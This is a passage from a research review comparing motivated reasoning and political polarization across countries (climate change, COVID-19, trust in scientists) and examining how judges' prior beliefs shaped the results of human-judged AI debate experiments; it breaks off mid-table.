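In high-emission countries, more educated people on the left were more concerned about climate change, but concern barely varied with education on the right, so the two sides were further apart among educated people. In low-emission countries, concern rose with education slightly more on the right than on the left. All of these differences are modest, even though they compare the top and bottom of the education scale.

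Concern did not fall with education in any of the four groups. The American studies that made this subject famous found that educated conservatives were sometimes more skeptical than uneducated ones. The Polish team told Science in Poland, in *Education and political views*, that this pattern is very rare and mostly American. The gap between left and right can grow with education in two ways that are easy to confuse. The sides can move in opposite directions, or both can move towards the scientific view, with the left moving further. The second pattern is more typical of rich countries, and it is much less worrying for anyone who hopes that better reasoning helps people find the truth.

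Development made the biggest difference to Europeans' support for climate policies. At the average level of development in the European survey, education went with more support on the left than on the right. In the model, this left-right difference disappears in a country about 0.05 points lower on the development index. Kossowska told Science in Poland that political views had little influence in Poland in the 2016 data, while education mattered.

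*Truth over identity* reached a different conclusion about whether education widens the gap. It covers 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel, and almost certainly uses the same European survey. It found that cultural worldviews and political identification together accounted for only 3.8% of the variation in climate beliefs, and that the divide was not greatest among the highly educated. As in the Polish analysis, more educated people across the political spectrum were more accepting of climate change. Since the data overlap so much, the different results must come mainly from how the researchers measured beliefs and ideology. If two teams can use the same survey and disagree about the interaction between education and ideology, that interaction is probably not very large.

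The reason rich countries are more divided is also unclear. One theory is that in countries that depend on fossil fuels, powerful interests threatened by climate policy pay for campaigns aimed at conservatives. In the 25-country data, people on the right in high-emission countries were less likely to accept that humans cause climate change, while politics made no clear difference in low-emission countries. But in the European survey, emissions did not affect the link between politics and this belief, and the link between politics and support for climate policy was stronger in low-emission countries. Fossil fuels may therefore help explain why the United States and Australia differ from India, but they don't explain the differences within Europe.

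### COVID-19 under different leaders

Climate change had been a political issue for decades before most of these surveys, but COVID-19 was new and reached many countries at about the same time, so researchers could observe opinions as they divided. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of between 640 and 700 people in each country on March 24, 2020, and surveys of new samples of similar size in Britain and the United States that December.

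Respondents said how dangerous they thought the coronavirus was and whether they believed various false claims about it. The table shows how strongly conservatism correlated with their answers.

| | United States | Canada | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in false claims, March | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Belief in false claims, December | 0.51 | – | 0.21 |
| Seeing the virus as a risk, March | −0.36 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
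| Seeing the virus as a risk, December | −0.54 | – | −0.18 |

Americans were more divided than Britons from the start, and the difference between the countries grew. Canada was closer to the United States. The December survey used shorter lists of questions, which may account for part of the increase, but the gap between Britain and the United States appears in both surveys.

The researchers combined tests of numeracy, scientific knowledge and reflective thinking with a test of whether people found meaningless sentences profound. In March, people who did well on these tests believed fewer false claims in all three countries. This was equally true of liberals and conservatives, so there was no sign that better reasoning increased the disagreement between them.

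By December, a sign of this had appeared in the United States. Reasoning ability correlated with belief in false claims at −0.43 among strong Democrats but only −0.21 among strong Republicans. The interaction in the statistical model implies a wider partisan gap at higher reasoning ability. For two Americans, one a standard deviation more Democratic than the average partisan and the other a standard deviation more Republican, belief in false claims differs by 0.64 standard deviations if both have low reasoning ability (one standard deviation below average). If both have high ability, it differs by 1.08, about 70% more.

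That is quite a large effect, but better reasoners in both parties still believed fewer falsehoods. The effect on false claims appeared when political identity was measured by party identification, but not when it was measured by liberal–conservative ideology.

Pennycook and colleagues reported this test only for Americans in December. In March, when they compared all three countries, they found no effect in any of them. The survey therefore can't show whether reasoning ability divides Americans more than Britons, but it suggests that such a division can appear within nine months of an issue becoming political.

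A much broader survey, *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* (Maglić, Pavlović and Franc, 2021), found even less division. It covered 12,490 people in 17 countries before vaccines were available, with questions about physical distancing, hygiene and support for restrictions such as lockdowns. Political orientation was not substantially related to any of these. The best predictor was open-minded thinking, which means recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to learn from others. People who scored higher on it reported more distancing and better hygiene, and supported restrictions more.

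By contrast, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking, which used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, were slightly less strict about hygiene and very slightly less supportive of restrictions. Maglić and colleagues found no strong evidence that politics changed how either kind of thinking related to what people did or supported, and the main relationships did not vary between political contexts.

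These results are less reassuring than they look. Maglić and colleagues measured behavior and policy preferences, which depend on much more than factual beliefs. A careful reasoner who lives alone, for example, may see little need to wash their hands more often. In the American data, too, reasoning ability predicted false beliefs well but precautions poorly. The survey of 17 countries also took place early in the pandemic, when better reasoners were no more divided than other people even in the United States.

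### Trust in scientists

More recent surveys have asked whether people trust scientists, which affects how they respond to evidence they can't check themselves. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* (Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 10,641 people in 26 countries on every inhabited continent. Trust in climate scientists was generally high, but lower on the political right. The divide was wider in English-speaking countries and in richer and more democratic ones. It was also somewhat wider among educated people, as in the American studies, but Remsö and colleagues describe that effect as small and uncertain.

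*Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* covers 69,534 people in 68 countries. On average, people trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general. The difference was larger on the right, though it varied considerably by country. In *Most people trust climate scientists less than other scientists but not everywhere*, Ghasemi, who worked on the analysis, told Scimex that right-leaning people in some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries tended to trust scientists more than others did. Ghasemi suggested that political leaders' attitudes might explain this better than people's own political views.

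*Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025) surveyed 7,800 Americans and found that the link between ideology and trust was stronger for some scientific occupations than for others. An AI debater that quotes a climate scientist could therefore persuade judges from some countries more than others, even if they all understand its argument equally well.

### How a gap can arise without biased reading

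Differences in trust can make people disagree even if they interpret everything they read sensibly. For example, three people might each start out thinking that a chemical is as likely to be harmful as harmless. They then read scientific reports, each from an independent team that found the chemical harmful. The first person thinks such reports are right 80% of the time, the second 55% and the third 45%. The table shows how confident each person should be that the chemical is harmful, if they follow the rules of probability exactly.

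| Belief about how often reports are right | After one report | After three reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 65% |
| 45% | 45% | 35% |

For the first person, each report multiplies the odds of harm by four (80 to 20), so three reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. The second person also comes to think harm is more likely, but more slowly. The third thinks the reports are wrong slightly more often than right, so each one makes harm seem less likely.

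Suppose that educated people simply read more reports. The gap between the first two people grows from 25 points to about 34, although both move towards the scientists' view. This resembles the pattern Czarnek and colleagues found in highly developed countries. The gap between the first and third people grows from 35 points to 63 as they move in opposite directions, which is the well-known American pattern. Even though nobody misread any reports, a survey would show greater polarization among the educated in both cases.

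Identity may still have an effect at an earlier stage, if people distrust scientists because their party does. But that is a different problem from misreading evidence and might need a different remedy, since a clearer table would not help much if people think someone made up the numbers.

Unequal information could also make better reasoners more divided by party. In the American COVID-19 data from December 2020, trust in particular news outlets predicted belief in false claims about three times as strongly as party identification did. When Pennycook and colleagues adjusted for media trust, the extra division among better reasoners was no longer statistically significant for false claims but remained for perceived risk. They had not planned this analysis in advance. Party loyalty probably also affects which outlets people trust, so adjusting for media trust may remove part of the effect they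 were looking for.

Party leaders can also create a gap by giving their supporters different messages. President Trump often contradicted his own experts on COVID-19, while Boris Johnson, Britain's Conservative prime minister, mostly deferred to his. Conservatives in the two countries came to hold quite different views of the virus. In the 1980s, conservatives put up little resistance when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though this too meant regulating industry on scientific advice. This suggests that conservatism by itself doesn't make people reject environmental science.

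These surveys also don't show whether people's politics or their beliefs came first, since each measured both at the same time. Some Americans may have become more conservative because they disliked climate policy. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in different places, and in some formerly communist countries, people on the right are no more likely than people on the left to call themselves conservative.

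## Why differences between studies are not yet differences between countries

The table compares the main experiments. It leaves out the studies from Benin and Uganda, which recorded votes and opinions of public services. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Country | Study | Topic | How researchers sorted people | Sample | Congeniality effect (points) | Larger among the numerate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
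| United States | Kahan and colleagues | Gun control | Party and ideology | 1,111 | 25 (low numeracy), 45 (high) | Yes |
| United States | Stagnaro and colleagues | Several political topics | Political side | 2,355 | 9 | No |
| United States | Maguire and colleagues | COVID-19 | Party | 1,500 | None found | – |
| Sweden | Lind and colleagues | Refugees and crime | Nation or world | 1,015 | 19 | No |
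| Sweden | Strömbäck and colleagues | Refugees; gender quotas | Nation or world; equality or free choice | 1,211 | – | Refugees no, quotas perhaps |
| Britain (mostly) | Connor and colleagues | Radicalization of immigrants | Cultural worldview scales | 746 | 16 | No |
| Britain | Gustafsson and colleagues | Prayer rooms and extremism | Authoritarianism | 974 and 1,004 | 26 (one experiment) | No |
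| Britain | Hutmacher and colleagues | Emission rules | Attitude to the rules | 556 and 1,198 | 4 or 5 | No |
| Australia | Nurse and Grant | Closing coal plants | Greens or One Nation voter | 504 | – | Yes, but doubtful |
| Denmark | Baekgaard and colleagues | Public and private hospitals | View of the public sector | 3,228 | – | – |
| China | Wang and colleagues | Fasting and exam scores | Muslim students only | 533 | – | – |
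| India | Badrinathan | Political rumors | BJP supporter or not | 1,224 | 2 | – |

These figures can't be used to rank countries by bias. British results range from 4 to 26 points and American ones from 0 to 45, so studies differ as much within a country as between countries. No two rows from different countries share both a topic and a way of grouping people. For example, the original American study was about guns and grouped people by party and ideology, while the first Swedish one was about refugees and grouped people by whether they identified more with their nation or with the world. If the effect is weaker in Sweden, the party system is only one of several possible reasons.

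The choice of whom to compare also changes the result, even in a single population. Suppose that people's leanings follow a bell curve, that bias is proportional to distance from the average, and that splitting everyone at the average gives a congeniality effect of 10 points. The effect would then be 12.5 points among people exactly one standard deviation from the average, and 19 points among those at least that far out. Gustafsson and colleagues found an effect of 26 points among people at least one standard deviation out. On these assumptions, they would have found about 14 points if they had included everyone.

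The COVID-19 survey by Pennycook and colleagues and the geoengineering experiment in England and the United States both avoided some of these problems by asking people in different countries the same questions. Americans were more divided than Britons in both studies. But neither study asked people to interpret evidence that had a right answer, so the difference could come from what people already believed.

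### A significant result and a null result

Kahan and colleagues found motivated numeracy in the United States, and Connor and colleagues did not find it in a mostly British sample. These results show a difference between countries only if the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

In the American study, the congeniality effect was 20 points (±16) larger among people who solved seven numeracy problems than among those who solved three. In Connor and colleagues' British study, the effect grew by about 2 points (±10) with each standard deviation of numeracy. If going from three problems to seven covers about two standard deviations, the British effect would grow by about 4 points (±20) over the same range.

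The estimated difference between the studies is therefore 16 points. Its margin of error, which combines the uncertainty in both studies, is √(16² + 20²), or about 26 points. Motivated numeracy could be 42 points stronger in the United States, equally strong in both countries, or 10 points stronger in Britain.

Pennycook and colleagues did compare their countries directly. In March 2020, the correlation between conservatism and seeing the coronavirus as less of a risk was clearly weaker in Britain than in the United States, by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44). In Canada it was weaker by 0.10 (about zero to 0.21), so Canadians may not have differed from Americans. The Canadian comparison is also less reliable because the recruitment website could match the American and British samples, but not the Canadian one, to the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

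### How researchers choose topics

Researchers usually pick an issue they know divides their own country. This is a sensible way to test whether the congeniality effect can occur there, but it doesn't show how common the effect is, because most factual questions don't divide people politically. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller also point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025) that the most divisive issues differ from place to place, using gun control as their example.

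Testing only the most divisive issue can even put countries in the wrong order. In one hypothetical country, one of 100 factual questions produces a 30-point congeniality effect and the other 99 produce none. In a second country, ten of the same questions produce an effect of 10 points each and the other 90 produce none. An experimenter who tests only the most divisive question in each country will conclude that people in the first are three times as biased. But averaged over all 100 questions, the effect is 0.3 points in the first country and 1 point in the second.

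Combining many studies doesn't solve this problem. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined studies of partisan bias and found an average correlation of 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). The analysis covers 51 experiments and more than 18,000 people, according to *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023). The result was consistent across political topics, but the studies only covered topics that somebody had thought worth testing for bias. Related effects vary more. The influence of party endorsements on opinion differs dramatically between contexts, according to *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026).

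Researchers can reasonably choose topics for an international comparison in two ways, depending on what they want to measure. Giving Americans and Swedes the same table about gun control shows how differently they judge that question. Giving Americans the gun table and Swedes one about refugees comes closer to showing how biased each group becomes when an issue divides it. But a larger effect in one country would then mean that its people are more prone to bias only if the two issues were equally divisive, so researchers would also have to measure how divisive each issue is.

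### Whether a scale measures the same thing abroad

To compare people from different countries, researchers also need a scale that measures the same thing in each language and culture. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and it comes in degrees. At a minimum, the same questions should group together in every country. Comparing how strongly an outlook is related to bias also requires that a given difference in outlook shift answers by the same amount in each country. Saying that people in one country are more hierarchical on average than people in another requires that people with the same outlook give the same answers in both countries.

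Kahan's individualism scale includes an item on whether people who succeed in business may enjoy their wealth as they like. In a country where most large fortunes come from government connections, a committed individualist might disagree. That person would then score as less individualist because of an opinion about corruption.

Studies that used the cultural worldview scales outside the United States offer indirect evidence of how well the scales work there. In England, people's scores were related to their views on climate change in the same way as in the United States, and Connor and colleagues found a congeniality effect on both scales, so the scales seem to measure something similar in Britain. The Indian results are harder to interpret, because hierarchical and individualist Indians were less skeptical about climate change than other Indians, the reverse of the American pattern. Indian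 politics may really differ in this way, or the questions may measure something else in India.

A formal test would fit the same statistical model to each country's answers and check whether every question relates to the underlying outlook in the same way. Consistent answers within each country aren't enough. Pennycook and colleagues' list of false claims about COVID-19 scored 0.80 for consistency in Canada, 0.79 in Britain and 0.84 in the United States, on a measure where 1 is perfect. These scores show that people who believed one claim tended to believe others, but not that believing them meant the same thing in all three countries.

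Even a simple question about ideology can be understood differently in different countries. In March 2020, Pennycook and colleagues asked people in all three countries to place themselves between "strongly liberal" and "strongly conservative". Americans use "liberal" to mean left-wing, but in Britain it can also describe someone who favors free markets, and Australia's Liberal Party is on the right. In December the researchers changed the labels to "left/liberal" and "right/conservative". Between the two surveys, the link in Britain between conservatism and seeing the virus as less of a risk rose from almost zero to 0.18. British opinion may have become more divided, but the clearer wording could account for some of the change.

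The table task has an advantage for comparing countries because its right answer is the same everywhere. People in some countries may be more used to reading tables, but researchers can measure that difference with the skin cream version.

### Identity or prior belief

Even a well-matched comparison would not show what causes the congeniality effect. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often can't show that wanting a conclusion makes people reason towards it. Swapping the column headings makes the result unwelcome to one side, but usually also makes it surprising to that side. Because the headings are assigned at random, researchers can tell that they changed people's answers, but not whether this happened because people disliked the result or because they didn't expect it.

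The table task may seem safe from this objection, since it asks what the numbers show and not whether gun bans really work. But people who aren't sure of their arithmetic have some reason to rely on what they already believe. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that a study of gun bans will show a fall in crime. She works through the table and gets a rise, but she knows that she gets such calculations right only 70% of the time. There are two possibilities:

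- The table shows a fall and she made a mistake: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The table shows a rise and she calculated correctly: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

She should therefore still be 63% confident (0.24 out of 0.38) that the table shows a fall, so she gives the wrong answer. If the table had shown a fall, the same reasoning would have led her to the right answer. She is more accurate when the result suits her side, even though she has no wish to protect her group.

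If she got such calculations right 95% of the time, her confidence in a fall would drop to 17% and she would trust her own result. On this account, bias should shrink when people are more numerate or the arithmetic is easier. That fits what happened when Gustafsson and colleagues printed the percentages in the table. People also make a less reasonable version of the same mistake. As Williams explains, they find an argument more convincing when they already believe its conclusion, even one as neutral as "roses are living things".

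Kahan and colleagues thought motivated numeracy could rule out explanations of this kind. If people misread evidence only because it is difficult, those who are better with numbers should do better whether or not they welcome the result. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) reply that motivated numeracy would not support the identity account even if the effect were real.

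In Kahan and colleagues' explanation, numerate people check the tempting answer only when they dislike it. Loyalty then motivates them to think harder, but their thinking is sound. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that numerate people often do the full calculation in a problem about skin cream, where nothing threatens their identity, so Kahan and colleagues need to explain why numerate people skip it when they like the tempting answer. These people may be afraid of what they would find, but deciding not to calculate is different from calculating in a biased way.

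This argument relies on a narrow definition, in which a motive has to distort how someone weighs evidence. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller's review also describes a broader view that includes checking unwelcome information more carefully than welcome information. The broader view is more useful for choosing judges, because a judge who checks only the arguments they dislike will make one-sided mistakes, however good the checking is. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre make the stronger point that motivated numeracy couldn't show whether loyalty or belief is responsible, because numerate people may know more about politics and so have firmer prior beliefs.

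Kahan answers the problem of prior belief by arguing that group loyalty causes both the belief and the biased reading of evidence. That may be true, but Williams objects that these experiments contain no information about where people got their beliefs. Supporters of a party may share its view of crime because they read the same newspapers.

The best reply from defenders of the identity account is experimental. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, ran four studies in which 4,010 people rated the quality of politically relevant research. Some rated it before they knew the results, which provided a benchmark, and others rated it afterwards. The studies also measured what people wanted to be true separately from what they believed, for example by asking whether they supported a policy and whether they thought it worked. Among people who knew the results, preferences and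 prior beliefs each biased the ratings independently. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, reports that the bias came mostly from marking down unwelcome studies rather than marking up welcome ones.

Measuring the two separately doesn't fully separate their effects. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller note that people may say a policy works because they want it, or want it because they sincerely think it works. But experiments that influenced the loyalties or obligations of randomly chosen participants found effects in the same direction. They include Kim's writing task in the United States, the reminder of the Brexit referendum in Britain and the clerics' article in China. None of these gave people new facts about the question they went on to judge, so identity probably plays some part. But nobody knows how much of a 10- or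 20-point congeniality effect it explains, or whether it explains as much in Sweden as in the United States.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Williams suggests three ways to separate the effects of motives from those of prior beliefs: use topics about which people have no beliefs, measure prior beliefs well enough to rule out their influence, or change the motives directly. One large international study could do all three.

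A study of how party systems affect identity-protective cognition would need many countries, perhaps a dozen or more, with different numbers of parties and different levels of hostility between them. If researchers compared only Sweden and the United States, they could not separate the effect of the party system from differences in schooling, news media and much else.

Everyone would read the same tables. One would be about skin cream, one about immigration, and several about issues that are especially divisive in one of the countries, so Swedes would read about gun control and Americans about gender quotas. Another would be about an invented policy, with a note saying which parties support it. Nobody could have a prior belief about that policy, although a party's support is a clue to whether a policy works.

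A week or two earlier, participants would say how likely they thought each real policy was to work and, separately, how much they wanted it to. They would also give their party, left–right position and side in a local division that the researchers had named in advance. Just before seeing the tables, a random half would write about what their political, religious or national group means to them, and the rest about a vacation. The researchers would also randomly assign the column headings.

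The researchers would mainly test whether the writing task increased the congeniality effect among people with the same prior beliefs. An increase would be good evidence that identity contributes to the effect. If the task made no difference and the effect closely followed prior beliefs, prior belief would be the better explanation. The researchers could then test directly whether the task had a larger effect in countries where parties are more hostile.

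This design has weaknesses too. Writing about a group may remind people of its arguments as well as their loyalty to it. The reminder may also have little effect in a country where politics is already on everyone's mind, so identity could appear to matter least in the countries where it matters most. The study would also need a far larger sample than any of the experiments in the table.

A survey would be a cheaper first step. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller recommend large cross-national surveys to find out which issues are linked to which identities in each country. Researchers need this information to name the local division in advance.

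## Who judged the AI debate experiments, and what they found

Most experiments on AI debate are not designed to find out how judges' beliefs affect their verdicts. Many use questions about a story the judge hasn't read, so the judge has no prior opinion about the answers. Two recent experiments recorded what judges believed before they saw a debate. The judges in one were Americans who disagreed about COVID-19, and those in the other were native English speakers who knew little about the technologies being debated. Neither study sorted its judges by party or country, so both show more about how well debate works when judges have prior beliefs than when they have group loyalties.

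### Americans who disagreed about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used Prolific to recruit judges who lived in the United States and were proficient in English. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

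The judges had to say whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking viral aerosols. All 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles.

Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In a consultancy session, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. After either kind of session, the judge answered again. The AIs could cite real web sources, including misinformation that supported the false answers, but the judges could not open the sources.

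The table shows how often judges were right before and after the 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after | Debate's lead afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |

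The 15.2 points in the top row are the difference between mainstream judges' accuracy after debate and their accuracy after consultancy. The figure is easy to misread because the study's abstract calls it an improvement for mainstream judges. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points and the skeptics' by 7.0. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

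Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant more than skeptics did. By my calculation from the published figures, they ended up agreeing with the consultant in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for skeptics. The difference was largest when a judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Mainstream judges then gave up the right answer 61% of the time, and skeptics 39%. I can only guess at the reason, but people who trust official sources may also tend to trust a fluent AI that cites its sources, which would make them easy to mislead when no opponent objects. The pattern itself is uncertain, because in Rahman and colleagues' statistical model, the difference between the two groups in how debate compared with consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

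The overall 10-point lead is also less reliable than it looks, because the debate judges were a better and more practiced group. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before the debates, these 51 were only about 2 points more accurate than the whole group had been before consultancy, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. The 6.9-point gain avoids this problem because it compares the same people's answers before and after a debate, although less careful judges might have gained less.

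Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared distance between a person's stated confidence and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges who heard from a consultant would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

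Debate corrected judges who started out wrong less often when they were confident in their answer. It corrected 62% of those with little confidence and 33% of those with a lot. Few sessions began with a judge who had so little confidence, so the 62% figure is rough.

### Equal accuracy can hide bias

After the debates, mainstream judges were right 71% of the time and skeptics 69%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalize the two groups' performance. If it does, the choice of which judges to recruit would be less of a worry, but equal performance doesn't show that either group was unbiased.

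Suppose half of the claims suit mainstream judges and half suit skeptics. If each group is right about 80% of the claims that suit it and 60% of those that don't, both groups score 70% overall, even though each has a congeniality effect of 20 points. To detect this, the researchers would have had to label every claim by the side it suited. For example, the false claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients would suit many skeptics. They could then have compared each group's accuracy on welcome and unwelcome answers, as researchers do with the table task.

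The study provides little evidence about the effect of politics either. The researchers asked judges whether they were conservative, liberal or moderate, and adjusted for the answer in their model of consultancy. In their model of debate, they adjusted instead for whether judges lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. They give no estimate of how political stance affected accuracy in either case. Pennycook and colleagues found that by the end of 2020, conservative Americans were much less likely than liberal ones to see the virus as a serious risk, so the skeptical judges were probably further to the right. But this design can't separate the effect of their politics from that of their beliefs about the virus.

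Climate change would be a useful second topic because researchers have surveyed opinion on it in so many countries, but only AI models judged the study's 184 climate claims. AI judges also produced the study's highest accuracy, 78.5%. In that test, GPT-4o played each of the human judges, using their age, politics, religion and views on COVID-19, and the debaters knew whom it was playing.

An AI playing a skeptic is a poor substitute for a human skeptic as a debate judge. Playing the part did not help the model predict people's verdicts. It agreed with the human judge 66% of the time in character and 68% out of character.

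### Wrong beliefs that no group defends

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that had a clear answer and on which people held only weak beliefs. They therefore avoided topics like COVID-19 and chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, including quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). They analyzed 507 human judgments from Prolific users whose first language was English.

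Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They then answered a more specific question on the same topic, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and lost interest. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed is likely to get the specific question wrong too. About half of the participants held the right general belief.

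Each participant then either read a three-round debate on the specific question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, or questioned a single copy that argued for one answer. Most then answered the same question again. Unlike Rahman and colleagues' judges, each person took part in only one session, so nobody could improve with practice.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate condition. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, although they became much more confident.

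Chance could account for some of the debate group's rise. The group happened to start well below 50%, and people who are guessing tend to score closer to 50% the second time, whatever they read in between. But people who guessed again would also have switched many right answers to wrong ones. Only 4 of the 38 who started out right did so, while 19 of the 54 who started out wrong switched to the right answer.

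Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. By my calculation, judges improved by 19 points more with debate than with consultancy, with a margin of error of 17. Their final accuracy was only 9 points higher, with a margin of error of 15.

In another version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% before the debate. A real improvement would be valuable because it would suggest that people had corrected their general belief and not just memorized an answer, but a difference of this size could be chance.

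People with the wrong general belief seemed to benefit most from the main debates. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while the accuracy of people with the right general belief rose from 62% to 70%. These gains don't show that debate overcomes identity-protective cognition, because the questions gave people little reason to protect an identity. No party or religion teaches that nobody has built a working quantum computer, so someone who wrongly believes this can change their mind without losing friends. Religious people might object to research on embryo models, but the question was whether such research exists, not whether it is right.

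These topics are much like the skin cream in the table task. Debates on them show whether debate can correct a mistake when the only obstacle is a prior belief, but not whether it can correct a belief that marks group membership.

Comparing the two studies doesn't show whether politically charged beliefs are harder to shift. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points on COVID-19 and by 16 on unfamiliar technology, but that difference could also arise because the technology study used a newer model and its judges started 22 points lower, which left them more room to improve.

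### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. For the voting results, they formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, from people who had read the same debate separately. The other two rows of the table come from participants who discussed the question in a chat room after reading the debate.

| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
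| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The first two rows give the accuracy of the group's decision, and the last two give the accuracy of individuals. The votes reuse answers from people in the other experiments, so they are not additional evidence that debate works.

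Voting helps when judges are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals answered correctly about 59% of the time after reading the debate. With that figure, the formula gives 63% for the group, almost exactly what the researchers found.

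When judges are right less than half the time, the same formula implies that a group will do worse than its members. Individuals with the wrong general belief were right about 44% of the time after the debate, so a group of three such people would be right 41% of the time. In the experiment, groups in which most members held the wrong general belief were right 42% of the time, compared with 83% for the other groups. Adding judges who share a mistaken belief therefore doesn't correct it, whether the belief comes from ignorance, a party or a national newspaper.

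Discussion made little difference to accuracy. The groups of people talked for 3 to 10 minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and their accuracy was about the same afterwards as before. In the mixed groups, each AI argued for one of the two answers, and the person's accuracy rose by about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers also set up all-AI panels and instructed each judge to hold a true or a false general belief. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view. In the panels of identical models, minority judges who were right did so more often than those who were wrong.

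This suggests that a varied panel can resist pressure to conform. However, the varied panels mixed both the underlying models and the characters those models played, so the researchers couldn't tell which mattered. The results also don't show that people from different countries would differ in a useful way.

### Judges who know what the AI thinks

Judges can also get a prior belief from the AI itself. Someone who knows that a system is usually right has a reason to accept its answer before examining any arguments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice when such a system is wrong. They used simpler methods than a full debate.

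In the first of two experiments, 192 Prolific users answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers recruited participants by approval rating, not by country. Each person answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

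Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's answers. Those who had read both arguments did slightly better than those who hadn't (73% and 69%), a difference that could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the result is encouraging for debate because oversight matters most when the AI is wrong.

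For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions did not help, and the two groups scored 73% and 74%.

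After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have found support for some of its statements and taken this as support for its conclusion. The same happened with later recruits, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every right answer. Unlike the participants in Gustafsson and colleagues' experiments, these freelancers had a strong financial incentive to be right, so money alone doesn't make people check an answer impartially.

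Group loyalty can't explain this bias, because the freelancers had only just learned the AI's answer and no political or religious group had a position on it. A judge with no stake in a question may still favor one side because of what they think the AI's own answer is.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 fluent English speakers in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and found that features of presentation unrelated to correctness also shifted judges' verdicts, by 8.6 percentage points on average.

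### No comparison between countries

None of these studies compares judges from different countries. For the three that measured the effect of prior beliefs or trust in the AI, the table shows how participants were chosen and which model argued.

| Study | Participants | AI that argued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Residents of the United States | GPT-4o |
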